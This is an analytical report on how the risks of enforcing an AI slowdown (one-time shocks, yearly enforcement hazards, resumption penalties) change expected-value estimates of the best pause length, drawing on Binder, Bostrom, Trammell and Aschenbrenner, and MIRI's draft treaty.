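# Counting the risks of enforcing an AI slowdown in expected-value models

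## How enforcing a slowdown creates risk, and where a model can enter it

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which developers build more capable AI systems. It can range from a company waiting a few weeks to deploy a new model to a worldwide ban enforced by data-centre inspections and the threat of force. Supporters want to give researchers time to learn how to make very capable systems safe before anyone builds them. Opponents point out that a slowdown would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and that the world would still face other dangers in the meantime.

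Enforcing a slowdown can itself cause harm. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training models may go to war over it, and surveillance meant to last a few years may become permanent. This report uses "enforcement-induced hazard" to mean the chance of catastrophe that imposing or policing a slowdown adds. Analysts who ask whether and how long to slow down often use expected-value models, which multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. They can include enforcement-induced hazard in such a model as a single risk at the start, as an extra risk for every year of delay, or as greater danger from AI when development resumes. The best length of a slowdown can depend on which of these they choose.

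In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies committed to a slower pace, and experts assessed their commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to slow the most advanced developers instead. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China.

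### Waiting as a trade between two risks

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk adds up while the operation is put off. The operation is much more dangerous than any one day of waiting, but the patient goes through it only once. Waiting can make the operation safer if a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. At some point, though, another day of waiting adds more risk from the disease than it removes from the operation.

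Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, expresses the same trade-off in a few lines of mathematics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The model separates "state" risk, which builds up while the world stays in its present condition, from "transition" risk, the one-off chance that launching advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Bostrom earlier called transition risk "step risk".

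The usual measure of state risk is the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Yearly hazards add up to a total hazard H, but yearly probabilities can't be added this way because the catastrophe can happen only once. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where e ≈ 2.718. A constant hazard of 1% a year for fifty years gives H = 0.5 and a probability of 39%, rather than 50%. When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to it. A hazard of 0.1% a year for ten years gives H = 0.01 and a probability of 0.995%.

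Now suppose that the background hazard, the yearly risk that continues whatever the policy, is b. Launching today would end in catastrophe with probability p0, and safety work reduces this risk at a rate r, so that after t years it has fallen to p0·e^(−rt). If a safe arrival at advanced AI is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of waiting t years is

V(t) = e^(−bt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

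The left-hand factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the right-hand factor is the chance of surviving the launch, so V is the chance of surviving both. V leaves out any benefit from having advanced AI sooner, as well as deaths from ordinary causes during the wait, which Bostrom's timing model does include.

Most of the comparisons that follow use p0 = 20%, r = 0.1 and b = 0.1% a year. The two rates follow Binder, who assumes that transition risk falls by 10% a year and that the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year. (Strictly, r = 0.1 means a fall of 9.5% a year. Bostrom converts a yearly fraction g into a continuous rate with r = −ln(1 − g), which turns 10% into 0.105.) Launching at once gives V = 80%. Waiting ten years lowers the transition risk to 7.4% but adds about 1% in background risk, and V rises to 91.7%. Binder's model supplies the calculus for finding the wait that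 maximizes V.

None of these inputs has been measured. Bostrom's tables use initial AI risks from 1% to 99%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. At r = 0.1, two years would lower a 20% risk only to 16.4%, so Amodei presumably assumes much faster safety progress. Lifland disagrees and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

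The background hazard depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter put the risk of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year. That is ten times the value of b in the example, but the commenter was counting disasters that would set humanity back by a hundred or a thousand years, not end it. Bostrom, replying to someone else, pointed out that a big nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity recovered in the long run. Enforcement risks are ambiguous in the same way. A war over a suspected secret data centre might kill many people and still leave humanity able to recover, and whether to give it full weight in the model is as much a moral question as a factual one.

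### Where enforcement enters the formula

Enforcement can change the formula in three places. With all the terms in, it becomes

V(t) = (1 − s) · e^(−(b + e)t) · (1 − k·p0·e^(−rt))

This extension is for comparison and has no counterpart in Bostrom's paper. Here, e with an exponent is still the constant 2.718, but the e next to b is a yearly risk.

The one-time shock, s, is the chance of catastrophe when governments impose the slowdown, and it doesn't depend on how long the slowdown lasts. The annual enforcement hazard, e, is an extra yearly risk for as long as they enforce it, so it is added to the background hazard. The resumption penalty, k, is the factor by which the slowdown multiplies transition risk when development restarts. With k = 1, the restart carries only the risk that remains after the safety work done by then, and with k = 1.5 that risk is 50% higher. If nobody slows down,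 s and e are zero, k is 1, and the value is 1 − p0, or 80% in the example.

The table uses s = 5%, e = 0.5% a year and k = 1.5, again only as an illustration. It shows the chance of catastrophe that each entry adds on its own. For k, this is the extra risk at launch, given that the world reaches that point.

| Length of slowdown | One-time shock (s = 5%) | Annual hazard (e = 0.5% a year) | Resumption penalty (k = 1.5) |
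| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 years | 5% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 30 years | 5% | 13.9% | 0.5% |

The expected losses from the shock, the annual hazard and the resumption penalty are of the same order for a ten-year slowdown, but they differ widely at one year or thirty. The shock is a reason not to start a slowdown, but once governments have taken that risk, it is no reason to stop early. The annual hazard adds almost no risk in a short slowdown and a great deal in a long one. The loss from the resumption penalty shrinks as the slowdown lengthens, because the penalty multiplies a transition risk that safety work keeps reducing. That result depends on holding the multiplier k fixed. If restarting becomes more dangerous as unused computing power accumulates, k should rise with the length of the pause, and a one-year pause should have a k much smaller than 1.5.

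Evidence about the total risk will not always show which entry to use. A forecaster who expects a ten-year slowdown to carry a 5% risk of catastrophic war could record it as s = 5% or as e = 0.51% a year, since −ln(0.95) is 0.0513 and a tenth of that is 0.51%. Both give the same V for a ten-year slowdown but different values for any other length, so the forecaster also needs a view on when during the ten years the war would come.

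### Fourteen ways for a pause to backfire

In most of his paper, Bostrom assumes that someone can set the launch date. He drops this assumption in the section "Theory of second best", because nobody fully controls the timing, and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probability or size for any of them, so the list can help a modeller decide which harms to include but not how large to make them. Bostrom also doesn't sort the harms into s, e and k. The sorting below is an interpretation, and a few of the harms could reasonably go elsewhere.

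Four of them behave mainly like an annual enforcement hazard. The clearest example is that a state might build a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, which could shift the future in a totalitarian direction. Someone may abuse the apparatus in any year it exists, and it may outlive the pause, so that the hazard continues beyond the period the formula covers. For as long as an international agreement lasts, countries may accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. A pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where Bostrom expects less transparency and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups. A pause could also cause a recession and a general gloom in which people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

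Three more harms fit the resumption penalty. First, if hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, the end of the pause releases an "overhang" of unused computing power and know-how that makes the next advance explosive. Society will also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In Bostrom's extreme version, the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them. Second, development may never really stop but move underground or to less scrupulous actors, so that whoever finally launches takes less care. This is not strictly a restart, but it has the same effect on transition risk. Third, a pause may come too early, leading people to conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would have helped. Parts of the harms under e also belong here, namely covert programmes run by cheating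 states and the weaker alignment work that Bostrom thinks a military project might do.

That leaves seven which fit none of the three entries. A pause prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI and to dangers that have nothing to do with AI, but b already covers this, and a modeller who raised e on the same account would count it twice. Badly designed rules that replace real safety work with box-ticking lower r. A brief moratorium that hardens into a permanent ban changes t, which the formula treats as the planner's choice. (Someone who regards never reaching superintelligence as a total loss could still enter the yearly chance of this hardening as part of e.)

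The other four come from the campaign for a pause, and they can happen even if no slowdown ever does. Those who warned of danger may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. Talk of a pause may draw states' attention to the strategic importance of AI and intensify competition between them. Some activists may turn violent, and attitudes may polarise until institutions can no longer pass sensible safety policy. AI firms and officials may band together and sideline safety researchers. These risks matter much more to someone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown than to a government deciding how long to keep an existing one. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety work as the milder alternative.

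Nothing on the list has to be a one-time shock. A modeller could enter the start of a recession or a first crisis over cheating as s, but Bostrom describes neither as a single event. The list does not include the case that fits s best, which is an attack on a country that refuses to stop.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint and shares many of the same worries. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) is most concerned that international restraint would concentrate power and give up ground to authoritarian regimes, and less concerned about backlash and overhangs. The formula handles lost ground poorly, because if a dictatorship launches first and the launch goes smoothly, V counts the outcome as a full success. Yet Amodei gives the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason against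 a pause. A modeller who shares this worry has to either class such an outcome as a catastrophe and raise k, or give some successful launches a value below 1.

### The charge that the list is mostly strawmen

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* answered Bostrom's list almost line by line and called most of it strawmen. The commenter argued that displaced development, cheating, military exemptions and useless regulation only show that a pause might fail, and that a failed pause does not make racing ahead any safer. A successful pause would also halt progress in computing and algorithms, so there would be no overhang, and governments would lift it only once the world agreed that it was safe to proceed or agreed to take the risk. The commenter also noted that the world controls nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism,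 and thought large data centres were currently no harder to control. The commenter granted that a pause in 2023 might have come too early. Amodei says much the same of 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. As of August 2026, Bostrom had replied to several other critics in the thread but not to this one, and nobody else had taken up the argument.

The objection is right about the baseline. Enforcement-induced hazard includes only the risk a slowdown adds. The commenter notes that AI firms are already pushing back against safety advocates, and whatever part of that would happen anyway should not count against a pause. The comparison with nuclear material is also a fair reason to keep e low for a regime that monitors only a modest number of large sites.

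But a government can only choose to attempt a pause, and the expected value of the attempt has to include the cases in which it leaks or collapses. Calling those cases "not a real pause" makes k equal to 1 by definition but leaves open how likely they are. The point about data centres may also stop holding over time. Carlsmith notes that restraining algorithmic research is much harder than restraining access to computing power, and that as algorithms improve, whatever computing power escapes control becomes more potent. A regime that is easy to police in its first year could therefore need far more intrusive policing in its tenth, which a constant e would not reflect.

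### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom expects different side effects depending on who pauses. They are mildest when a developer reaches AGI ahead of its competitors and spends some or all of its lead on extra precautions. This pause requires no regulator or enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, so the risk of a permanent ban is small. In the formula, s and e are close to zero. But the pause would be short. Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead at present and puts any lead at a few months. A competitor might also agree to halt if the case for caution were very strong, which would lengthen the pause somewhat.

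A government moratorium can last longer, but it raises the risks of bureaucratisation, militarisation and a coup by those already in power. It may also stay in place after it stops being useful. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it on technical grounds than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI. A rule that allows AGI once it meets safety standards might be better than a flat ban in theory, but legislators would struggle to write the criteria precisely enough.

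An international prohibition shares many of these problems. If it covers all new frontier systems and includes effective verification, it could avoid some of the militarisation and coup risk that comes with national exemptions. But it makes permanent abandonment more likely, because development could not continue in any country, and the enforcement regime might itself drift towards global totalitarianism. Tight enforcement therefore raises e in the formula, while loose enforcement raises k, because development then continues in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes. Carlsmith adds that if a regime is also meant to support alignment research and approve further steps once they are safe, the participating countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets, and AI development may become more centralised. A regime designed for a high r could therefore also have a higher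 e.

Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centres were idle.

The proposals of late 2026 do not match any one of these kinds. Amodei wants a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, even on generous assumptions about how widely it applied. Lifland's own plan begins with a pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then aims for an international deal, because the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown Lifland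 thinks necessary. Under the plan, if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause might well be short. With k fixed at 1.5, the resumption penalty in the example adds 9 percentage points of risk after one year, compared with less than 4 after ten.

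## Binder's survival model: an added risk for every year of delay

Binder's model already includes one yearly risk, the background hazard, so it is the easiest model for showing the effect of adding a second. In the model, humanity can build a superintelligent system at any time, and the chance that the system is aligned depends on when it is built. An aligned system leads to a "win-state" in which humanity achieves its full potential, and an unaligned one leads to extinction. The planner cares only about the probability of reaching the win-state.

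Binder values all win-states equally and ignores outcomes worse than extinction, though they would be easy to add. Binder also assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence will succeed. Allowing for failure would not change the comparison between trying and waiting if a failed attempt did little harm and left the world as it was before.

### When to launch

Let S be the probability that the world survives until year t, and q the probability that a launch in that year goes well (q is 1 minus the transition risk). The chance of reaching the win-state is S·q. Since the background hazard b reduces S by a fraction b each year, the yearly change in S·q is

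S · (q′ − b·q)

where q′ is the yearly rise in q. This is positive as long as q′/q is greater than b. So a planner should keep waiting while the proportional yearly gain in safety exceeds the background hazard, and launch when the two are equal. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this the safety-versus-exposure condition and uses a version of it to value an extra month of pause. Binder warns that it is only a local test. Safety could stall for a while and then improve again, and a planner who launched during the stall would have launched too early.

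If the transition risk p falls at a constant rate r, then q′ equals r·p and the condition becomes r·p/(1 − p) = b. Solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = b/(b + r)

This is the highest transition risk worth accepting. It doesn't depend on the initial risk p0, which affects only how long the world has to wait for the risk to fall to p*. With Binder's rates, which the shared example also uses, p* is about 1%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes about 30 years to fall that far.

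Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Many actors should accept even more risk, because they care about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, and these face more threats than the human species does. A government that fears nuclear war might use a much higher b, such as 1% a year, which would put its threshold at 9.1%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger. If the technique lowered the transition risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

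The model also implies that if the background hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is. Such a hazard makes extinction certain in the end, so launching with any chance of a win-state is better than never launching. After t years the chance of success can't be more than e^(−bt), while launching today succeeds with probability 1 − p0, so a wait longer than −ln(1 − p0)/b is never worthwhile. With p0 = 20% and b = 0.1%, the limit is 223 years, however fast safety research goes.

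### What an annual enforcement hazard does to the length

Binder's model has no enforcement in it. With the annual enforcement hazard e added to b, the threshold rises to (b + e)/(b + e + r), and the best length becomes

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0 · (b + e + r)/(b + e))

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies this to the shared example (p0 = 20%, r = 0.1, b = 0.1% a year). The last column is V.

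| Annual enforcement hazard | Highest acceptable transition risk | Best length of slowdown | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.1 years | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 23.2 years | 93.6% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 12.6 years | 87.5% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 7.0 years | 83.4% |
| 2% | 17.4% | 1.4 years | 80.2% |
| 2.4% | 20% | none | 80% |

Even an enforcement hazard of 0.1% a year shortens the best slowdown by seven years. The background hazard is also 0.1% a year, so adding the enforcement hazard doubles the risk from each year of delay. That roughly doubles the transition risk worth accepting at launch. Safety work at r = 0.1 takes 6.9 years to halve the transition risk, and the planner can now launch one halving earlier. The effect depends on the size of e relative to b. If the background hazard were 1% a year, the best slowdown without enforcement risk would be 7.9 years, and an e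 of 0.1% would shorten it by less than a year.

The last years of a long slowdown achieve little. By year 25 the transition risk is down to 1.6%, and another year of safety work improves the chance of a good launch by only 0.17%. The background hazard of 0.1% a year already offsets more than half of that gain, so even a tiny enforcement hazard would cancel the rest.

For the same reason, a planner who gets a small e slightly wrong loses little. If a government plans to wait 30 years because it assumes e = 0, but the true value is 0.1%, the chance of survival is 93.2%, against 93.6% under the best plan. If the true value is 1%, the 30-year plan gives 71.1%, which is worse than launching at once. An e of 1% also lowers the upper limit on a worthwhile wait from 223 years to 20.

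The break-even value of 2.4% comes from the first year, when safety work does the most good. Safety work that year improves the chance of a safe launch by r·p0/(1 − p0), or 2.5%, and the background hazard offsets 0.1 percentage points of that gain. If enforcement adds more than 2.4% risk a year, even a short slowdown does harm. Governments that have to commit to a fixed term can tolerate less added risk, about 1.4% a year for a ten-year slowdown and 0.6% for a thirty-year one.

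All these figures depend heavily on r, the rate of safety progress. At r = 0.5, which is closer to what Amodei seems to expect of a slower pace, a slowdown remains worthwhile until e reaches 12.4% a year. At r = 0.02, it stops being worthwhile once e reaches 0.4% a year. Judging whether the dangers of enforcement outweigh the benefits of a slowdown therefore requires an estimate of r as well as e.

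### The argument from exposure

In Binder's model, a slowdown only prolongs the background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue more generally that delay is dangerous. Their hazard rate depends on the level of technology. Some technologies, such as methods for engineering pathogens, raise it, and others, such as vaccines, lower it. They conclude that if the hazard depends on nothing else, slowing down for the sake of long-term survival is "misguided".

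To see why, add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A)/g(A) dA

Here X is the total hazard over all time, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and g(A) is how fast the world passes through that level. A stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year adds 0.02 to X if it lasts ten years and 0.01 if it lasts five. The world has to pass through a dangerous stage either way, and faster progress shortens the time spent in it, though it may also bring the stage forward and make people living through it feel less safe.

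The result holds only if technology keeps advancing and eventually drives the hazard towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary change of speed makes no difference. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

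This basic model doesn't show that the future will be safe, so the paper adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard rises at first and later declines, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. Faster growth then brings the safer period sooner. In the paper's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, but the economists chose the parameters to produce those two figures.

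In the simulation, the long-run chance of survival is about 65%. A sudden jump that puts technology ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt to all technology at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points. By comparison, ten years of safety work in the shared example reduces the transition risk from 20% to 7.4%. The exposure argument is therefore a reason to set b above zero, as Binder does, but at 0.1% a year it is far too weak to settle the question of AI by itself.

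### Whether the argument covers a slowdown of AI alone

Some commentators have applied the result to AI. *AI acceleration*, an article about the paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks. It suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

The paper's basic result is narrower, covering only a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the result fails. Technology grows more dangerous as it advances, while safety tools and policies improve on their own schedule. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and the safety term x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%.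 If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, technology outpaces safety work by enough to make the total hazard infinite, and the chance of survival is zero.

Binder's model has the same structure. Its transition risk falls with calendar time, whether or not AI advances, and a slowdown is meant to take advantage of that decline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed. Gan's model separates the danger of having a given AI system, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance in capability. Slowing research adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each advance.

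Much therefore depends on whether safety knowledge can accumulate during a halt to AI development. Amodei's remark that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment implies that some of it can't. In the extreme case, where all safety progress comes from more capable models, r is zero during a halt and waiting brings no safety benefit. The one-dimensional model also fits better if AI comes to drive most other research, because a halt would then delay new vaccines and other protective technologies too.

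Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second limit to their argument, which applies when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. They assume that this yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the development time, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Going faster reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ = 1, and doubles the risk for each doubling of speed if ζ = 2. A good policy response widens the range of ζ in which speed helps, but only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety. In the simulation described above, that is about 25 years away.

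Building advanced AI may well belong here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk in conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* from January of the following year, and call the effect of speed ambiguous. They place the AI model of the economist Charles Jones in the neutral case, ζ = 1. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long to run a growth-boosting AI that carries a 1% extinction risk for each year of use. He treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, so his model addresses how far to go with AI, and the speed of getting there plays no part. His answer ranges from 40 years to less than three, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

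By December 2025 the two economists had shifted their emphasis from whether to accelerate to which speed is safest. In the abstract of the new version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), they describe the risk-minimizing growth rate of technology as "typically positive" and possibly high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest speed may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This result rules out stopping all technology forever, but it is compatible with slowing AI for ten or even thirty years.

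A constant b also omits one-off dangers from other new technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that postponing superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to these dangers, which a well-aligned system might have prevented. A modeller who expects such a technology within the next twenty years should raise b around its expected arrival date.

### Which enforcement dangers recur every year

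The calculations so far assume that e is the same in every year of the slowdown. For some dangers this is a fair approximation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long halt, requires enforcement everywhere because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Each year of such a regime brings new inspections, and any of them could lead to a false accusation or uncover real cheating. A regime that lets safety research continue is even harder to enforce. According to Gan's list of what regulators must observe under different rules, they would have to check both that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the computing power set aside for safety is used for safety. The two kinds of research are difficult to tell apart, so disputes could arise for as long as the pause lasts. An official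 could also abuse the enforcement agency's powers in any of those years.

Other dangers are concentrated at the start. Governments have to decide what to do about countries that refuse to join, and inspectors make more mistakes while they are new to the work. Since the proposed agreement can come into force in stages, each stage could bring a crisis of its own, and those crises would stop once the last stage was in place. There are also reasons to expect e to grow. The same proposal warns that new methods which get much more out of running or fine-tuning existing models would endanger the agreement and its verification. (Gan has a separate model of a US–China agreement in which the hazard rises with the age of the pause.)

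The timing of the enforcement risk can reverse the recommendation. If enforcement adds 0.05 to the total hazard over ten years, spread evenly, the risk is 0.5% a year and the best slowdown lasts 12.6 years. If the whole risk instead falls in the first two years, it is 2.5% a year until enforcement becomes safe. At the start, the gain from safety work is 2.5% a year and the combined hazard is 2.6%, so under Binder's rule the planner should launch immediately. The chance of success does fall from 80% to 79.4% over the first two years, but it reaches 91.4% if the slowdown lasts the full 30 years, which is higher than any slowdown achieves when the risk is spread evenly. Binder warns that local tests like this one can mislead when the rate of safety progress changes, and here a changing hazard has the same effect.

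The size of e also depends on what would happen without a slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a halt, assumes that developing advanced AI "could easily lead to conflict", for example if China learned that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage and threatened war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which covers how the United States could make a preventive war over its AI less likely, notes that analysts disagree dramatically about how likely such a war is. If enforcement replaces a tense race with a calmer standoff, e could be negative.

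Comparing yearly risks can still mislead, because a race may be over much sooner than a slowdown. For example, a race might carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophic war and end in a launch after two years, while a slowdown halves the yearly risk but lasts ten years. The total war risk is then 2% for the race and 4.9% for the slowdown. With the shared inputs, the slowdown still gives a higher chance of survival, 87.2% against 81.8%, even if safety research goes just as fast during the race. Its advantage comes entirely from the eight additional years of safety work.

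## A worldwide ban backed by force: a single risk at the start

Under some proposals for halting AI worldwide, governments may have to use force against a country that refuses to stop. If that confrontation happens when the ban takes effect and no others follow, its danger belongs in the formula as a one-time shock.

Two closely related proposals spell out what the force would involve. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The second is a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a global ban. The draft treaty's clause on the use of force, *Article XII*, is almost word for word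 the same as the agreement's. Neither ban has an end date, although Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### What would happen to a country that refused or cheated

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (advanced Nvidia chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that stay out lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and may face sanctions.

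A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which the accused must provide within five days. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, can then call an inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to open the site. The drafters chose short deadlines hoping that members would wait for a ruling before using force.

The draft calls the use of force "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them on credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The draft describes these actions as escalatory and a last resort, and outside emergencies members are expected to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A member that attacks must publish its reasons and its conditions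 for stopping, and may not annex territory. A country that withdraws from the agreement must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries may still attack it if it later works towards superintelligence.

Some details of the draft could make war more likely. The council must agree by consensus to any inspection, so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. A strike, however, needs no prior approval, only a council review afterwards. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that promise doesn't bind countries that never joined, which are among the most likely targets.

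Yudkowsky and Soares expect little resistance from leaders who understand the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they want the coalition to warn clearly in advance that it would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. They think the coalition might have to attack a country that defied the ban, and that saving humanity would justify this even if the country's response led to war.

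Yudkowsky (2026) considers a harder case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, in which North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. He would have diplomats warn North Korea to shut the site down, and have the coalition destroy it with conventional weapons if the warning failed. He thinks North Korea probably wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons by the coalition, and any violence by private individuals.

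He doesn't say how likely the retaliation is, but we can still work backwards to the level of risk at which a ban would stop being worthwhile.

### How large a shock a ban can absorb

With a one-time shock and no other enforcement risk, the chance of survival is

V(t) = (1 − s) · V₀(t), where V₀(t) = e^(−bt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

The shock reduces the value of every possible delay by the same proportion, so the best length stays where it was. In the shared example that is 30.1 years, whether s is 1% or 15%. Only the option of not slowing down at all escapes the factor (1 − s), and its value stays at 1 − p0, or 80%. The break-even shock for a ban of length t is therefore

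s* = 1 − (1 − p0)/V₀(t)

| Length of ban | Survival without a shock | Break-even shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 80.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 81.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 years | 83.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 years | 91.7% | 12.8% |
| 30 years | 96.1% | 16.7% |
| 80 years | 92.3% | 13.3% |

A government that would take a 10% risk of catastrophe to impose a thirty-year ban should refuse a 3% risk for a one-year ban. The last row covers eighty years, about the time since the first atomic bomb, because Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that might be long enough. With these inputs, an eighty-year ban is far longer than the best delay, but it still beats launching at once unless the shock is above 13.3%.

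The rows for short slowdowns help show whether force is justified at all. The MIRI drafters estimated in 2025 that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until someone else caught up. Coercing third countries could extend those two years to thirty. The thirty-year ban should therefore be compared with the two-year agreement as well as with no slowdown. Compared with the agreement, the ban comes out ahead only if its initial risk is below 13.1%, assuming the agreement carries no such risk.

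A ban also has to last long enough to make up for the risk of imposing it. In the example, that takes two and a half years for a 5% shock, 6.4 years for a 10% shock, and 15 years for a 15% shock. If the ban collapses before then, the world has run the risk of war and ended up worse off than if it had never tried. If the ban is equally likely to last thirty years or collapse after one, the break-even shock is 10.1% instead of 16.7%.

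The initial AI risk matters even more. A ban can't remove more risk than AI poses, so the break-even shock is always below p0. The MIRI drafters argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and should be enough for governments to act. But if p0 is 10%, the best delay is 23 years and the ban is worthwhile only if the shock is below 7.0%. Their conclusion might well still hold, but supporting it requires an estimate of the war risk.

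Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, so the test is easy for them to pass. At p0 = 95% the break-even shock is 94.7%, and it would still be 93.9% if safety research moved at a fifth of the assumed speed (r = 0.02). Someone who holds their view of AI can accept a substantial risk of nuclear war with North Korea without being unusually indifferent to it. Someone who puts the AI risk at 5% can accept a shock of at most 2.5%, so much of the argument about air strikes on data centres is about p0.

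### Whether the confrontation ends when the ban begins

A single shock is the right model if there are only a few holdouts, the coalition knows who they are, and disabling their hardware keeps them from starting again for a long time. The MIRI drafters consider a version of the ban that would come close to this, in which governments scrap existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Most of the danger would come at the start, in getting countries to give up their chips.

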